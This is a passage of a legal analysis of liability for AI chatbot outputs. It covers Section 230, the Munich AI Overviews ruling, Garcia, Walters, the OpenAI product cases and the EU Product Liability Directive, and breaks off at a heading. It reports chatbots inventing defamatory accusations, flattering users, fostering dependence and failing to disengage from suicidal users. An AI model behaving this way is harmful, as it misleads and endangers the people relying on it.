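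A developer can dispute premise 4 by saying that it cannot predict each answer. Reason, a libertarian magazine, asks whether a chatbot might count as a separate information content provider, so that its developer would be hosting another party's speech. The statute defines a provider as a "person or entity", and software fits neither term well. The law professor Eugene Volokh warned in the same article that immunity for the developer would leave a libelled person with no recourse, because nobody can collect damages from a chatbot. Unpredictability better supports the argument that the company took reasonable care than the argument that somebody else was speaking.

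Most prominent opinion is against Section 230 immunity. Chris Cox, a former congressman who co-wrote the law, said in 2023 that it would be no defence when ChatGPT creates illegal content. According to GZERO Media, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested at a Supreme Court hearing that chatbots would not be protected. Volokh and Bambauer take the same view in *Can AI Libel You?* (2026). None of these statements binds a court. *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech* (2024) is more cautious and finds that any Section 230 analysis depends heavily on the technical details of the system.

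The argument that a filtered output is the company's own statement is hard to rebut when a model invents a damaging fact in reply to a neutral question. It is much weaker when the model repeats a source or follows a user's instructions. A court would probably have to assess the output sentence by sentence.

### A defence that companies seldom test

As of December 2026, no American court appears to have decided whether Section 230 covers a chatbot's answers. In August, Crowell & Moring still described the use of the defence for recent generative AI features as an issue of first impression. The best-known cases have not resolved the question. OpenAI won *Walters v. OpenAI* on ordinary defamation law, and in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* the court left publisher-based defences for later.

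Google did not invoke Section 230 when it asked a Delaware court to dismiss *Starbuck v. Google LLC*. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, had sued over 22 statements by Google's AI tools, including invented accusations of sexual assault and a conviction for assault. Google argued that he had not properly alleged damage, publication to anyone else, or knowing or reckless falsehood (Adams, 2026). For the purposes of the motion, it assumed that an AI output can be defamatory. In July 2026, Judge Adams refused to dismiss the case and took no position on that assumption.

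The Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?* offers an explanation for this restraint. AI companies want protection under both the First Amendment and Section 230, and testing either one risks a ruling that AI output is not speech, which could remove both protections. OpenAI had a good chance of winning *Walters* without taking that risk. It has not given up the Section 230 defence, which it listed in its November 2025 answer to the Raines' complaint.

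The two shields are also hard to use together, because a company that calls an output its own protected speech will struggle to say that somebody else provided it. Litigation over Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, shows this tension. A Minnesota law in force since August 2026 exposes companies to liability of up to $500,000 if people use their technology to create realistic nude images of someone, according to MPR News' *Minnesota Now with Nina Moini* (2026). xAI asked a federal court to block the law on free-speech grounds. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) argues that the free-speech interest belongs to Grok's users and not to xAI.

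Minnesota's position that users are the speakers seems to help xAI with Section 230, but the state does not need xAI to be the author to regulate its tool. A printer can likewise be liable for making counterfeit banknotes that a customer designed. Three Tennessee teenagers are also suing xAI over sexual images that Grok allegedly made from their photographs. Miller (2026), in *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits*, says that case could test Section 230. xAI has sued one of its users over what Grok produced, although The Next Web's *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* notes that xAI is defending several claims that the company is the one responsible.

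In *California v. Meta* (August 2026), the Ninth Circuit held that a company cannot immediately appeal when a trial court denies it Section 230 immunity. In *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, Cope (2026) expects the ruling to make lawsuits longer and more expensive. Much of Section 230's value to an AI company is that it can end a case before the plaintiff's lawyers see the company's internal documents, such as its records of filter tests.

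Congress could settle the matter but has not. In June 2023 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill to remove Section 230 protection from claims involving generative AI. Senator Ted Cruz blocked an attempt to pass it by unanimous consent that December, and the bill lapsed when that Congress ended. In *Maybe Section 230 doesn't shield AI companies from liability, after all*, Marcus wrote about a bill that had never come to a vote, as far as Marcus knew, and cited a forecast that gave it a 1% chance of becoming law. Such a bill would matter less if courts accepted the authorship argument, because Section 230 as written would then not protect most harmful answers.

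### The Munich ruling on Google's AI Overviews

On 28 May 2026, the Munich Regional Court I ruled on the authorship question in a case where nothing like Section 230 applied. The case, 26 O 869/26, concerned AI Overviews, the generated summaries that Google shows above its search results. Two related publishing companies had found that searching for one of their names with the German word for "scam" produced a summary beginning with "Yes". The summary said that the publisher was known for dubious business practices and linked it to companies that trap people in unwanted subscriptions.

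PPC Land, a marketing news site, describes the written judgment in detail. None of the linked sources connected the publishers with those companies. The first source the summary cited, a law firm's article, did not mention the publishers.

German law separates someone who makes a statement from someone who merely helps it to spread. Vetrugno, in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, explains that courts had long put search engines in the second group, so they were liable only after someone notified them of an obvious violation. The Munich court put Google in the first group for its AI Overviews, and gave three reasons:

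- The summary used its own words and structure. It answered the query with a "Yes", arranged the material under headings that no source had used, and ended with advice on what to do.
- It contained claims that appeared in none of the sources. The court gave this the most weight.
- Otherwise the victims would have no adequate remedy. They could not sue the source websites, which had never made the claims, and Google would have had to remove only obvious violations.

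The first two reasons resemble premises 3 and 5 of the American argument. One can apply without the other, because an accurate summary of a false article would use its own words but add no new claim. The third reason, a victim's need for a remedy, is of a different kind because it may show who should answer for a statement but does not show who made it. It would carry less weight in the United States, where Section 230 already leaves some people without a remedy, such as those defamed by an untraceable user.

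Google relied on two earlier decisions of Germany's Federal Court of Justice. In 2018, that court held that search engines had no duty to check content in advance, partly because the internet would be unusable without them. The Munich court replied that ordinary links already make the internet usable, so AI Overviews are a convenience. It added that Google could compare a summary with its sources without contacting anyone. The other decision, from 2013, concerned autocomplete. The Munich court distinguished it because autocomplete suggests a query, while an overview gives an answer.

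Google also argued that users know not to trust AI blindly and can follow the links. The court answered that casual readers may take a self-contained statement at face value, and that a reader's ability to check a statement does not excuse the speaker. It added that the feature would lose much of its usefulness if everyone had to check every link.

The court rejected the publishers' complaint about the claim that they worked with a debt collector, because it did not consider that claim damaging enough to make Google prove it true. It also refused to ban a statement that appeared in neither summary and that readers could at most have inferred. Google must pay 80% of the court costs and faces fines of up to €250,000 for each repetition of the banned claims.

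The ruling is an interim injunction, and Google has said it plans to appeal. There is no sign yet of an appeal decision. Interim cases in Germany cannot go beyond the regional appeal court, so the Federal Court of Justice will probably take up the question in another case, such as a pending appeal from Hamm. Other German courts have taken a similar approach. Vetrugno cites a Hamburg ruling from September 2025 that applied personality rights to a chatbot's fabrication. In the same month, a Frankfurt court accepted that a false AI Overview could be unlawful but dismissed the claim because the summary at issue was not false.

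### The false accusation against the doctor

In the clinic example, the assistant falsely told a patient that a doctor had lost their licence for stealing opioids. In an American court, the developer would have a weak Section 230 defence. The patient supplied only a subject and no source contained the accusation, so everything defamatory in the statement came from the model.

The clinic might have a stronger defense under Section 230 than the developer. The statute protects any "provider or user" of an interactive computer service from liability for another's content, and from the clinic's point of view the developer's model wrote the answer. Read literally, the statute could therefore protect the clinic but not the developer. The doctor would reply that the clinic helped to develop the answer through its system prompt and presented the assistant as its own. A neutral instruction to be helpful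 seems to contribute little to a false statement about opioids, but an instruction to "always give a confident answer about our staff" would contribute more.

The result could also depend on which details the patient supplied. Suppose the patient had written, "My doctor lost a licence for stealing opioids. Write a warning to other patients." The developer would then have a better defence, because the accusation came from the patient. But if the assistant added an invented date and number of stolen pills, those details would be its own, as the new advertising lines were in *Bouck*.

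Even if the defence failed, the doctor would still have to show, as in *Starbuck*, that someone else received the statement. If the clinic kept its conversation logs, they could settle that. Starbuck, as a public figure, must also prove that Google knew the statements were false or was reckless about whether they were, but a doctor with no public role would usually have to prove only negligence.

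The Munich court's reasoning would make the first steps of the doctor's claim easier. The answer is self-contained and has no source, so it would count as the operator's own statement, and the operator would have to prove that it was true. German law does not require proof of fault for an injunction against repeating a false statement, but an injunction would not compensate the doctor. The publishers in the Munich case had already notified Google twice, and the court left open whether a duty to check might begin only with a notice. The doctor may not hear of the accusation, and so could not give notice, until patients start to cancel.

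The Munich court held Google responsible because Google had introduced the system and alone controlled the algorithms. In the clinic example, the clinic introduced the assistant but the developer controls the model, so the ruling would not show which of the two companies is the operator.

### Whether blocking some answers makes the rest the company's own

*Stratton Oakmont* offers an argument that a filtered output is the company's own statement. A company that checks every answer and blocks some has had a chance to stop the rest, so it has in a sense approved them. Some American courts have reasoned similarly about recommendations. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a federal appeals court held that Section 230 did not protect the algorithm that had shown a child a video of a dangerous challenge, because the selection was TikTok's own expression. By the same reasoning, perhaps blocking is expression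 too. But in *Patterson v. Meta* (2025), as Quinn Emanuel reports, a New York appeals court held that recommendation algorithms remain protected editorial functions.

This argument adds little in a developer's case. If the accusation against the doctor is the developer's statement, that is because the developer's model wrote it, and the model would have written the same sentence with the filter switched off. The material contribution test requires a contribution to what makes the sentence unlawful, and a filter that gives the sentence a score near zero and passes it on does not make one.

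A filter that changes an answer, however, can make it harmful. In *Roommates.com*, the court gave the example of an editor who removes "not" from a message that someone "did not steal the artwork". The editor is responsible for turning a harmless message into a libel. A filter can do this by accident. Suppose the clinic's assistant is showing an answer live: "The medical board investigated the doctor for stealing opioids. It found that a former colleague had taken them." If the filter reacts to the drug reference and stops the text after the first sentence, the patient reads an accusation that the complete answer would have corrected. The filter's supplier would then have helped create the harm, even if it had no part in writing the original answer.

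Filtering bears more directly on what a company knew than on who wrote the text. The *Bouck* plaintiffs argued that Meta knew the advertisements were fraudulent because they had passed through its review. Meta replied that the review was largely automated and might miss violations. Seeborg held that giving software "the first pass" did not allow Meta to claim ignorance. The advertisements were obviously absurd, so the ruling may not extend to a plausible sentence about a doctor's licence. Goldman criticises the ruling for not addressing the hard question of when a machine "knows" something.

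The Munich court also considered it relevant that Google could have checked its summaries against their sources. Microsoft offers a similar optional check for answers that depart from a customer's documents. A company that leaves such a check off may find it harder to argue that nobody could have caught the error, but leaving it off would not make the statement any more the company's own.

The original concern behind Section 230 was that liability would discourage moderation. That concern is weaker for a developer. Prodigy could have avoided being a publisher by not moderating, but a developer is still the author of a false statement its model has written, even if it removes the filter. The concern is stronger for a clinic that adds its own filter to a model someone else built. If blocking a few answers made the clinic a co-author of all the others, it could lose whatever protection Section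 230 gives it, and its lawyers might advise it to leave the filter out.

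## When an inadequate filter is a defect or a failure of care

A company that cannot use Section 230 is not automatically liable, because the injured person still needs a legal ground for making it pay. The doctor in the clinic example would sue for defamation. The patient who took methotrexate every day would more likely claim that the assistant was a defective product, that the companies behind it were careless, or both. Those claims raise three questions:

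- Is the system a product? Strict liability for defects covers products, and usually not services or ideas.
- Is its design defective? This concerns the system itself, however careful its maker was.
- Did the company take reasonable care? This concerns the company's conduct, and it applies to products and services alike.

Defect and negligence claims can have different outcomes. A careless company might lose a negligence case even if the court considers its chatbot a service rather than a product. In March 2026, a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features that harmed young users. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* notes that courts are still deciding whether such features count as products.

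Plaintiffs usually bring both kinds of claim. George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026) explains that the product label matters so much to defendants because it brings in a well-developed body of law that some consider highly punitive.

### Two tests for a defective design

Under the consumer expectations test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when using it in a foreseeable way. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) reports that the Raines describe ChatGPT in these terms. The test works best for dangers that people understand from everyday life. In *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), California's Supreme Court held that juries should not use it when the answer depends on technical trade-offs, such as how a car's wheel and floor should behave in a particular collision.

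A filter's mistakes are hard to judge by what people expect of it. Most people would expect a clinic's AI assistant not to recommend a fatal dose. But they have no clear expectation about how often a filter should fail to catch such a recommendation, and the more they hear about chatbot errors, the less safety they may expect.

Under the risk-utility test, a design is defective if its risks outweigh its benefits. In *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), the California court told juries to consider how serious and how likely the danger was, whether a safer design was feasible, what it would have cost and what disadvantages it would have had. California is unusual in that once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer has to prove that the benefits outweigh the risks.

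In many other states, the plaintiff must propose a reasonable alternative design. Texas, for example, requires one that would have prevented the injury or significantly reduced its risk, without substantially impairing the product's usefulness. It must also have been technologically and economically feasible when the product left the seller's control. In 2015, Florida's Supreme Court declined to impose such a requirement, so the same chatbot could be defective in Florida but not in Texas.

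This requirement could be a serious obstacle for people suing AI companies. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) points out that developers often cannot trace an output to specific programming, which makes it hard to say what they should have designed differently. An output filter reduces this problem because the patient's lawyer, who may not know how to change the model's weights, can point to a separate component with a threshold, a list of categories and a setting for what happens when it is triggered.

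The patient might instead allege a manufacturing defect, meaning that one item departs from the intended design, like a bottle with a flaw in the glass. The patient could argue that the developer never intended the assistant to recommend a daily dose. But every user gets the same software, and a filter designed to catch 95% of dangerous answers still conforms to its design when it misses one. Most claims about missed answers will therefore probably allege a design defect.

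### Which alternative would have stopped the wrong dose?

In one version of the clinic example, the threshold is at the default of 0.5 and the wrong answer scores 0.1. Suppose the assistant in that version gives 20,000 answers about medicines each month, and two of them contain a dangerous dose and score 0.1. The invented figures below compare the existing design with two alternatives.

| Design | Dangerous doses stopped | Harmless answers blocked |
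|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 0.5 | 0 of 2 | 100 |
| Threshold just below 0.1 | 2 of 2 | 4,000 |
| Threshold of 0.5, plus a check of every dose against a drug reference | 2 of 2 | 150 |

The lower threshold blocks 1,950 extra harmless answers for each dangerous dose it stops. A jury might still think that worthwhile, because a patient who gets no answer can call the clinic, while one who gets the wrong dose may die. But if 1% of the extra blocked answers contained urgent advice, 39 patients a month would not receive it. An assistant that refuses a fifth of all questions about medicines may also be so unhelpful that the clinic switches it off. In a state like Texas, the developer could argue that the lower threshold would substantially impair the product.

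The dose check is a much better candidate, since it stops both errors with 50 extra blocks. The developer could reply that the plaintiff chose this check with hindsight. Before the injury, nobody knew whether the assistant's worst mistake would be about doses, allergies, pregnancy or something else, and each check costs money and slows the answer. That reply would be stronger for an obscure interaction between two drugs than for methotrexate, because daily dosing of methotrexate is a well-known error.

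An alternative design only counts if it would have made this patient's injury less likely. Checking the whole conversation would not have helped, because the patient asked one ordinary question. A rule that ends the chat after repeated warning signs would not have helped either, because there were none before the wrong answer appeared.

Both ideas matter more in long conversations in which the danger builds up. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* notes that the Raines allege ChatGPT failed to disengage. Ending a chat has its own risk, since it may leave a suicidal person alone, so a court would need evidence about whether people do better when the chatbot stops or when it continues and directs them to a crisis line.

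The patient's case is easier if the clinic had raised the threshold to 0.8 and the answer scored 0.6. The alternative design is then the developer's default, which was free and already in use elsewhere. The main evidence against the patient would be the number of harmless answers the default had blocked. Whether the clinic or the developer should pay is a separate question.

### What reasonable care would require

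A negligence claim weighs similar costs and risks, but looks at what the company should have done with what it knew or ought to have known. Judge Learned Hand put this as a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm it would prevent and L is the size of the loss. Suppose the dose check costs $2,000 a month and would prevent an injury worth $1,000,000. If the chance of that injury is 1% a month, the expected loss is $10,000 and leaving out the check is negligent. If the chance is 0.1%, the expected loss is $1,000 and it is not.

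The parties would mostly argue about P. Internal tests that showed frequent dose errors would help the patient's case. A company that never tested for these errors could say that it did not know about them, but the patient would answer that a reasonable company would have tested a medical assistant before offering it to patients.

### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

The best-known American ruling on whether a chatbot is a product came in a case about Character.AI, an app for chatting with invented characters. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in 2024 after becoming attached to a character based on one from *Game of Thrones*. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company behind the app, its founders and Google. On 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss most of the claims.

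The defendants argued that Character.AI was a service. Conway accepted that courts generally do not treat ideas or words as products, and cited decisions that refused to apply strict liability to a video game and to *Dungeons & Dragons* material. But Conway also cited a Florida case in which a man hit by a Lyft driver blamed the company's app for distracting the driver. That court treated the app as a product because the complaint was not about any idea the app expressed. Conway likewise held that Character.AI was a product as far as the claims arose from defects in the app rather than from "ideas or expressions within the app."

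The alleged defects included the lack of an age check or a way to report problems, the characters' human mannerisms, and users' inability to exclude indecent content. The last allegation is very close to a claim that the app needed a better output filter.

Filters are hard to classify under the distinction between an app's defects and its expression. A missing filter looks like a defect, but a plaintiff can show that a filter was inadequate only by pointing to sentences it should have stopped, and those sentences look like expression. Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, calls the distinction "illusory" because nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does. This objection is weaker for an age check, which works the same way whatever the chatbot writes.

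Character Technologies also argued that the First Amendment barred the claims because its users had a right to receive the chatbot's words. Conway allowed the company to assert its users' rights but was "not prepared" to hold "at this stage" that the output was speech. Conway thought the defendants had not explained why words strung together by a language model are speech. Goldman considers this plainly wrong and thinks it more sensible to ask who the speaker is.

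On negligence, the plaintiff alleged that releasing the app created a foreseeable risk that the defendants could control. Conway held that this was enough for a duty of care, although the defendants had no special relationship with Setzer.

Garcia's lawyers overstated the ruling. Tech Justice Law's *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025) announced that the model was a product and its outputs were not protected speech. Conway had left the speech question open and accepted product status only for some claims. Conway also assumed that Garcia's allegations were true, and so did not find that the app was defective or that it caused the death. In July 2025 the court refused to let the defendants appeal early.

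No higher court is likely to review the ruling now. In January 2026 the parties agreed to settle, and the court dismissed the case, giving them 90 days to finalise the settlement or reopen the case for good cause. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* reports that the companies also agreed to settle related suits in Colorado, New York and Texas. Other plaintiffs can cite the ruling as an example, but it does not bind other courts.

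### The coordinated cases against OpenAI

The largest test of these theories is now in San Francisco. On 3 February 2026, a California Superior Court judge's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) brought together twelve lawsuits as the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, JCCP 5431. A Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding (JCCP) lets one California judge manage related cases from several counties. OpenAI supported the petition. The Raines opposed it, as did First County Bank, which is suing on behalf of a woman whose son killed her and then himself. In March, *California Court Coordinates 10 Product Liability Actions Involving ChatGPT* (Mealey's, 2026) reported that the state's Judicial Council had agreed to coordinate an initial ten.

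The plaintiffs who asked for coordination claim that OpenAI sold an unreasonably dangerous product without reasonable testing or guardrails, and failed to warn users about it. They object to several features that they think fostered dependence:

- memory that stores intimate personal details
- human-like expressions of empathy
- a tendency to agree with users and flatter them
- constant encouragement to continue the conversation
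- availability at any hour.

An output filter may satisfy a plaintiff who complains about missing guardrails. A plaintiff who complains about flattery wants a different model, and a filter would be a poor remedy because a flattering tone can be harmful even if no single sentence is.

OpenAI calls ChatGPT "a software-based service" in its filings, according to the National Law Review, so the company evidently means to dispute that ChatGPT is a product. As of December 2026, no ruling in the proceeding appears to have decided that question or whether the design was defective. The February order suspended the cases until they had a coordinating judge and barred new challenges to the complaints in the meantime.

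Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, report that the advocacy group Tech Justice Law helped file four more suits in October and expects them to join the proceeding. The estate of the son in First County Bank's case has filed a separate suit, which OpenAI has failed to stop, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. The eight state attorneys general who sued in October mainly argue instead that OpenAI falsely presented its products as safe. A state could win on that theory without showing that any particular filter was defective.

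Two other suits in California's state courts come closer to the clinic example. In one, a woman with epilepsy died after ChatGPT allegedly designed a schedule for reducing her seizure medicine (Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). In the other, a Florida pastor claims that ChatGPT's medical advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance, delayed treatment until a blood clot reached the lungs (Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*).

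A dose check might not have been enough in the epilepsy case, because the right schedule depends on the patient's history. The alternative design might have to be an assistant that refuses to write such schedules at all. Refusing would also affect people who cannot see a doctor and would otherwise stop their medicine abruptly, which can be dangerous too.

### Why OpenAI won *Walters*

In May 2025, a Georgia court assessed reasonable care in *Walters v. OpenAI* using evidence, not just allegations, and gave judgment to OpenAI without a trial. Frederick Riehl, a journalist, had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit from a link. ChatGPT first said it could not open the link, but after repeated attempts it invented a summary in which Mark Walters, a radio host, was accused of embezzling money from a gun-rights organisation. Riehl found out within about an hour and a half that the summary was false.

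According to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025), the court found that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact, because OpenAI's terms of use warned about inaccuracies and ChatGPT had told Riehl that it could not read the document. The court also treated the warnings as evidence that OpenAI had not been negligent.

The other main evidence of care was OpenAI's effort to reduce errors. An expert for OpenAI testified that it led the industry in this work. Walters offered nothing to rebut this, and the court noted that he had "identified no evidence of what procedures a reasonable publisher" would have used, as quoted in Goldman's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*. Walters argued that it was negligent to release a chatbot that OpenAI knew would make false statements. The court rejected this argument because accepting it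 would have imposed strict liability, which Georgia's defamation law does not allow.

OpenAI had other grounds for winning. The court considered Walters a public figure, so he would have had to meet the same higher standard of fault as Starbuck. Walters also admitted that he had suffered no damage.

The patient in the clinic example could avoid several of these problems. The injury is severe, and a patient has far less reason than Riehl to doubt the answer. A small notice that "AI can make mistakes" might not outweigh the clinic's own recommendation of the assistant. A warning is also a weaker defense to a design claim, because under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, it is no substitute for a reasonably safe design.

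Leading the industry also does not prove reasonable care. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats without working radios missed a storm warning and lost their barges. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the appeals court found the boats unseaworthy because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt an obvious precaution. The patient would still need the kind of evidence that Walters lacked, such as expert testimony on how a careful developer tests for dose errors and what this developer left out.

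*Garcia* and *Walters* are consistent because Garcia only had to allege facts that would support a claim if true, while Walters had to produce evidence. Quinn Emanuel concludes from the early cases that AI developers may be more exposed to claims about design and duty of care than to claims that treat them as publishers.

### If a filter can block song lyrics

A plaintiff may argue that a company able to stop its chatbot from reproducing copyrighted lyrics could also have stopped it from giving dangerous advice. The lyrics filter at least shows that the company can check an answer before the user sees it and will accept some delay and some wrongly blocked answers. If the company accepted these drawbacks to avoid lawsuits from music publishers but not to protect patients, a jury may think less of its priorities.

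A working filter for copied lyrics does not prove that a filter for content encouraging suicide would have worked. Software can catch copied lyrics by comparing the output with a collection of songs, and a long exact match is strong evidence of copying almost regardless of who is asking. There is no similar collection of everything that might encourage a suicidal person, and the same sentence may help one reader and harm another. Overblocking also carries a different risk, because someone in a crisis who is refused may not ask again, while a user who is refused lyrics can find them elsewhere.

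The comparison works much better for methotrexate. Few common medicines are taken weekly, so a developer could list them and check any answer that mentions one alongside the word "daily", which is almost as mechanical as matching lyrics. In general, the argument depends on how similar the two detection tasks are. A filter that recognises disguised requests for weapons would be better evidence than a lyrics filter that a company could detect disguised suicidal intent, though the error rates might still be very different.

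### When the company improves the filter afterwards

Developers update their filters often, so a better version will usually exist by the time a case reaches trial, and the plaintiff will want to show it to the jury. Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence restricts this in federal courts. A later measure that would have made the injury less likely cannot serve as proof of negligence, a design defect or the need for a warning. The rule is meant to avoid discouraging companies from fixing dangerous products.

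Despite this rule, if the company claims that a better filter was not feasible, the plaintiff can use the improvement to prove that it was. The rule also does not cover changes made before the injury. If the developer had added a dose check for hospitals in March and the clinic's patient fell ill in May, the patient could use the March change as evidence.

California's state courts are more favourable to plaintiffs. Their rule excludes later improvements as proof of negligence, but the California Supreme Court held in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) that it does not apply to strict liability. The plaintiff in that case could tell the jury that the manufacturer had switched from aluminium to a stronger iron for the part that allegedly failed. The cases against OpenAI are in California and include both negligence and strict liability claims, so a judge could let the jury consider OpenAI's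 October 2025 mental health update when deciding whether an earlier version was defective, but tell it to ignore the update when deciding whether the company was negligent.

Even if a jury learns that the company improved its filter after the injury, the improvement may not prove much, because a filter that works in 2026 may depend on a model that did not exist in 2024. The plaintiff would need to show that the company could have made the change before the injury, perhaps by producing an engineer's proposal that managers had postponed.

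### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The EU's new product liability directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, will treat software as a product, including AI systems and software that people use through the cloud. It replaces rules from 1985 and applies to products put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026, so no court has yet applied it to a chatbot. It excludes free and open-source software that is developed and supplied outside any commercial activity.

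The claimant does not have to prove carelessness. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, and several of those that the directive lists bear directly on filters:

- how people can reasonably be expected to use the product
- the needs of the group it is meant for, such as patients or children
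- the effect of any ability to keep learning after its release
- whether a product meant to prevent damage failed to do so.

The drafters gave a smoke alarm as an example of a product meant to prevent damage. An output filter has a similar purpose, so failing to catch a harmful dose would count against it. But this is one of several circumstances to consider, and the public may not be entitled to expect a filter that never fails.

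Warnings protect companies less under the directive than they protected OpenAI in *Walters*. According to its preamble, a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. Companies also cannot exclude their liability by contract.

The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to most private property and the loss of private data. It would cover the patient's injury and might cover a diagnosed psychosis that a chatbot made worse, but it would not cover damage to the doctor's reputation.

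A defendant could still argue that a wrong answer is not a defect in the software. The preamble states that information is not a product. In a 2021 case against the Austrian newspaper *Krone*, a reader had a toxic reaction after following a health column that recommended leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when the author meant minutes. The EU's Court of Justice held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

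A developer could compare the assistant's advice to take methotrexate daily to the horseradish column. The patient would reply that a newspaper only carries advice that somebody wrote, while the assistant is software that produces advice on request. The patient's argument seems stronger, because including AI systems would achieve little if everything a chatbot writes were mere information. The Court of Justice may eventually have to decide the question.

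Claimants must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. If a claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. In the patient's case, this could include the filter's scores, its test results and a record of every change to the threshold. A court must presume that the product was defective if the company fails to disclose such evidence, if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.

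Another presumption may matter more for AI. The court must presume a defect or causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely but would find it excessively difficult to prove, especially because the technology is complex. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

Manufacturers remain responsible after the sale for as long as they control the product, which includes being able to supply updates. They can usually escape liability by proving that the defect probably did not exist when they released the product, but not if it comes from software under their control or from the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe. A developer that hosts its own model and learns in June that the filter misses weekly medicines could therefore be liable for an injury in September, even if the filter was acceptable when it launched in January. The developer could still argue that nobody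 could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states may limit that defence.

Under the directive, the existence of a better product or a later update does not by itself make the earlier version defective. Unlike the American rule, the directive's rule does not keep the improvement out of evidence, so it could still support other proof.

The cut-off date could cause disputes about services that change constantly. A chatbot already on the market by 9 December 2026 stays under the old rules, which did not make clear whether software was a product. A model launched in January 2027 would come under the new rules. A substantial modification could also bring an old system under the new rules, but a small change to a filter's threshold probably would not.

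The 27 member states must turn the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. In December 2025, Germany's cabinet approved a bill to replace the country's 1989 product liability act. National laws should be similar, because the directive generally forbids both stricter and more lenient rules. The deadline still matters to claimants, because an EU directive does not by itself let one private party sue another. In a country that misses it, a patient would have to rely on existing national law, which judges must interpret in line with the directive as far as the national law's wording allows.

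## What a company must do once its filter detects danger

A filter can detect a dangerous answer without preventing the injury. In the version of the clinic example where the filter flags answers but does not block them, it scores the wrong methotrexate dose at 0.9, but neither the clinic nor the developer opens the review queue in time. The patient no longer needs an expert to show that a better filter was possible, because this one detected the error. The dispute is over what the clinic and the developer knew and what they had to do about it.

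### Scores, reviewers and legal knowledge

A score of 0.9 is a classifier's estimate, and it may sit in a log that nobody reads. A reviewer who opens the flagged answer and recognises that methotrexate is taken weekly knows that a patient is in danger. Courts generally treat what employees learn while doing their jobs as the company's knowledge, so the clinic knows too, even if the reviewer forgets to tell a manager.

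A company can also be liable for what it should have known, which lawyers call constructive knowledge. A supermarket can be liable for a puddle that lay in an aisle for hours even if no employee noticed it. An unread review queue is similar, and perhaps worse for the clinic, because it set up the queue to find problems.

Deliberate ignorance can count as actual knowledge. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the US Supreme Court applied this rule to people who believe a fact is very probably true and take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. A manager who closes the queue because it keeps turning up dangerous doses might meet that test, but one who only falls behind in reading it would not.

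Negligence usually requires only constructive knowledge, while aiding and abetting requires actual knowledge. There is little authority on whether a filter's score alone can amount to actual knowledge. In *Bouck*, automated review did not excuse ignorance, but the falsehoods were much more obvious than a wrong dose. Many flags are also wrong. In the earlier example with a million outputs, only 16% of the filter's blocks were correct, so a flag from that filter would be a good reason to have a person review the output, but not to call the police.

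### No general duty to rescue

American law generally imposes no duty to rescue. Someone who sees a stranger drowning may walk away, even if they could easily throw a rope. By the same rule, a company that merely learns of a user's plan to hurt someone has no duty to act unless an exception applies.

The rule that people have no general duty to rescue others shields bystanders from liability, but not people who created the danger. A driver whose truck breaks down across a road must take reasonable steps to warn other traffic, even if the breakdown was nobody's fault. This distinction matters a great deal for chatbots because they usually answer the user, so the company may be more than a bystander. In *Garcia*, the risk the app created was enough to establish a duty of care, even without a special relationship.

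Special relationships are the other main exception. A hotel owes some protection to its guests, a school to its pupils, and a jail to its prisoners. In *Regents v. Superior Court* (2018), California's Supreme Court held that universities have such a relationship with students during classroom activities. The case arose after a student who the university knew had delusions stabbed a classmate in a laboratory. In each of these relationships, one side depends on the other, which has some control over the danger.

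A person who confides in a chatbot for hours a day may well depend on it. The company can end the conversation but cannot control what the person does afterwards. *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988) is also a difficult precedent for plaintiffs. A young man had died by suicide after counselling from his church's pastors, and California's Supreme Court held that counsellors who are not therapists have no duty to refer a suicidal person to a professional. AI companies can argue that a chatbot has even less of a duty than a pastor. Plaintiffs can reply that their complaint covers what the chatbot told the user as well as the missing referral.

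### The duty to protect a threatened person

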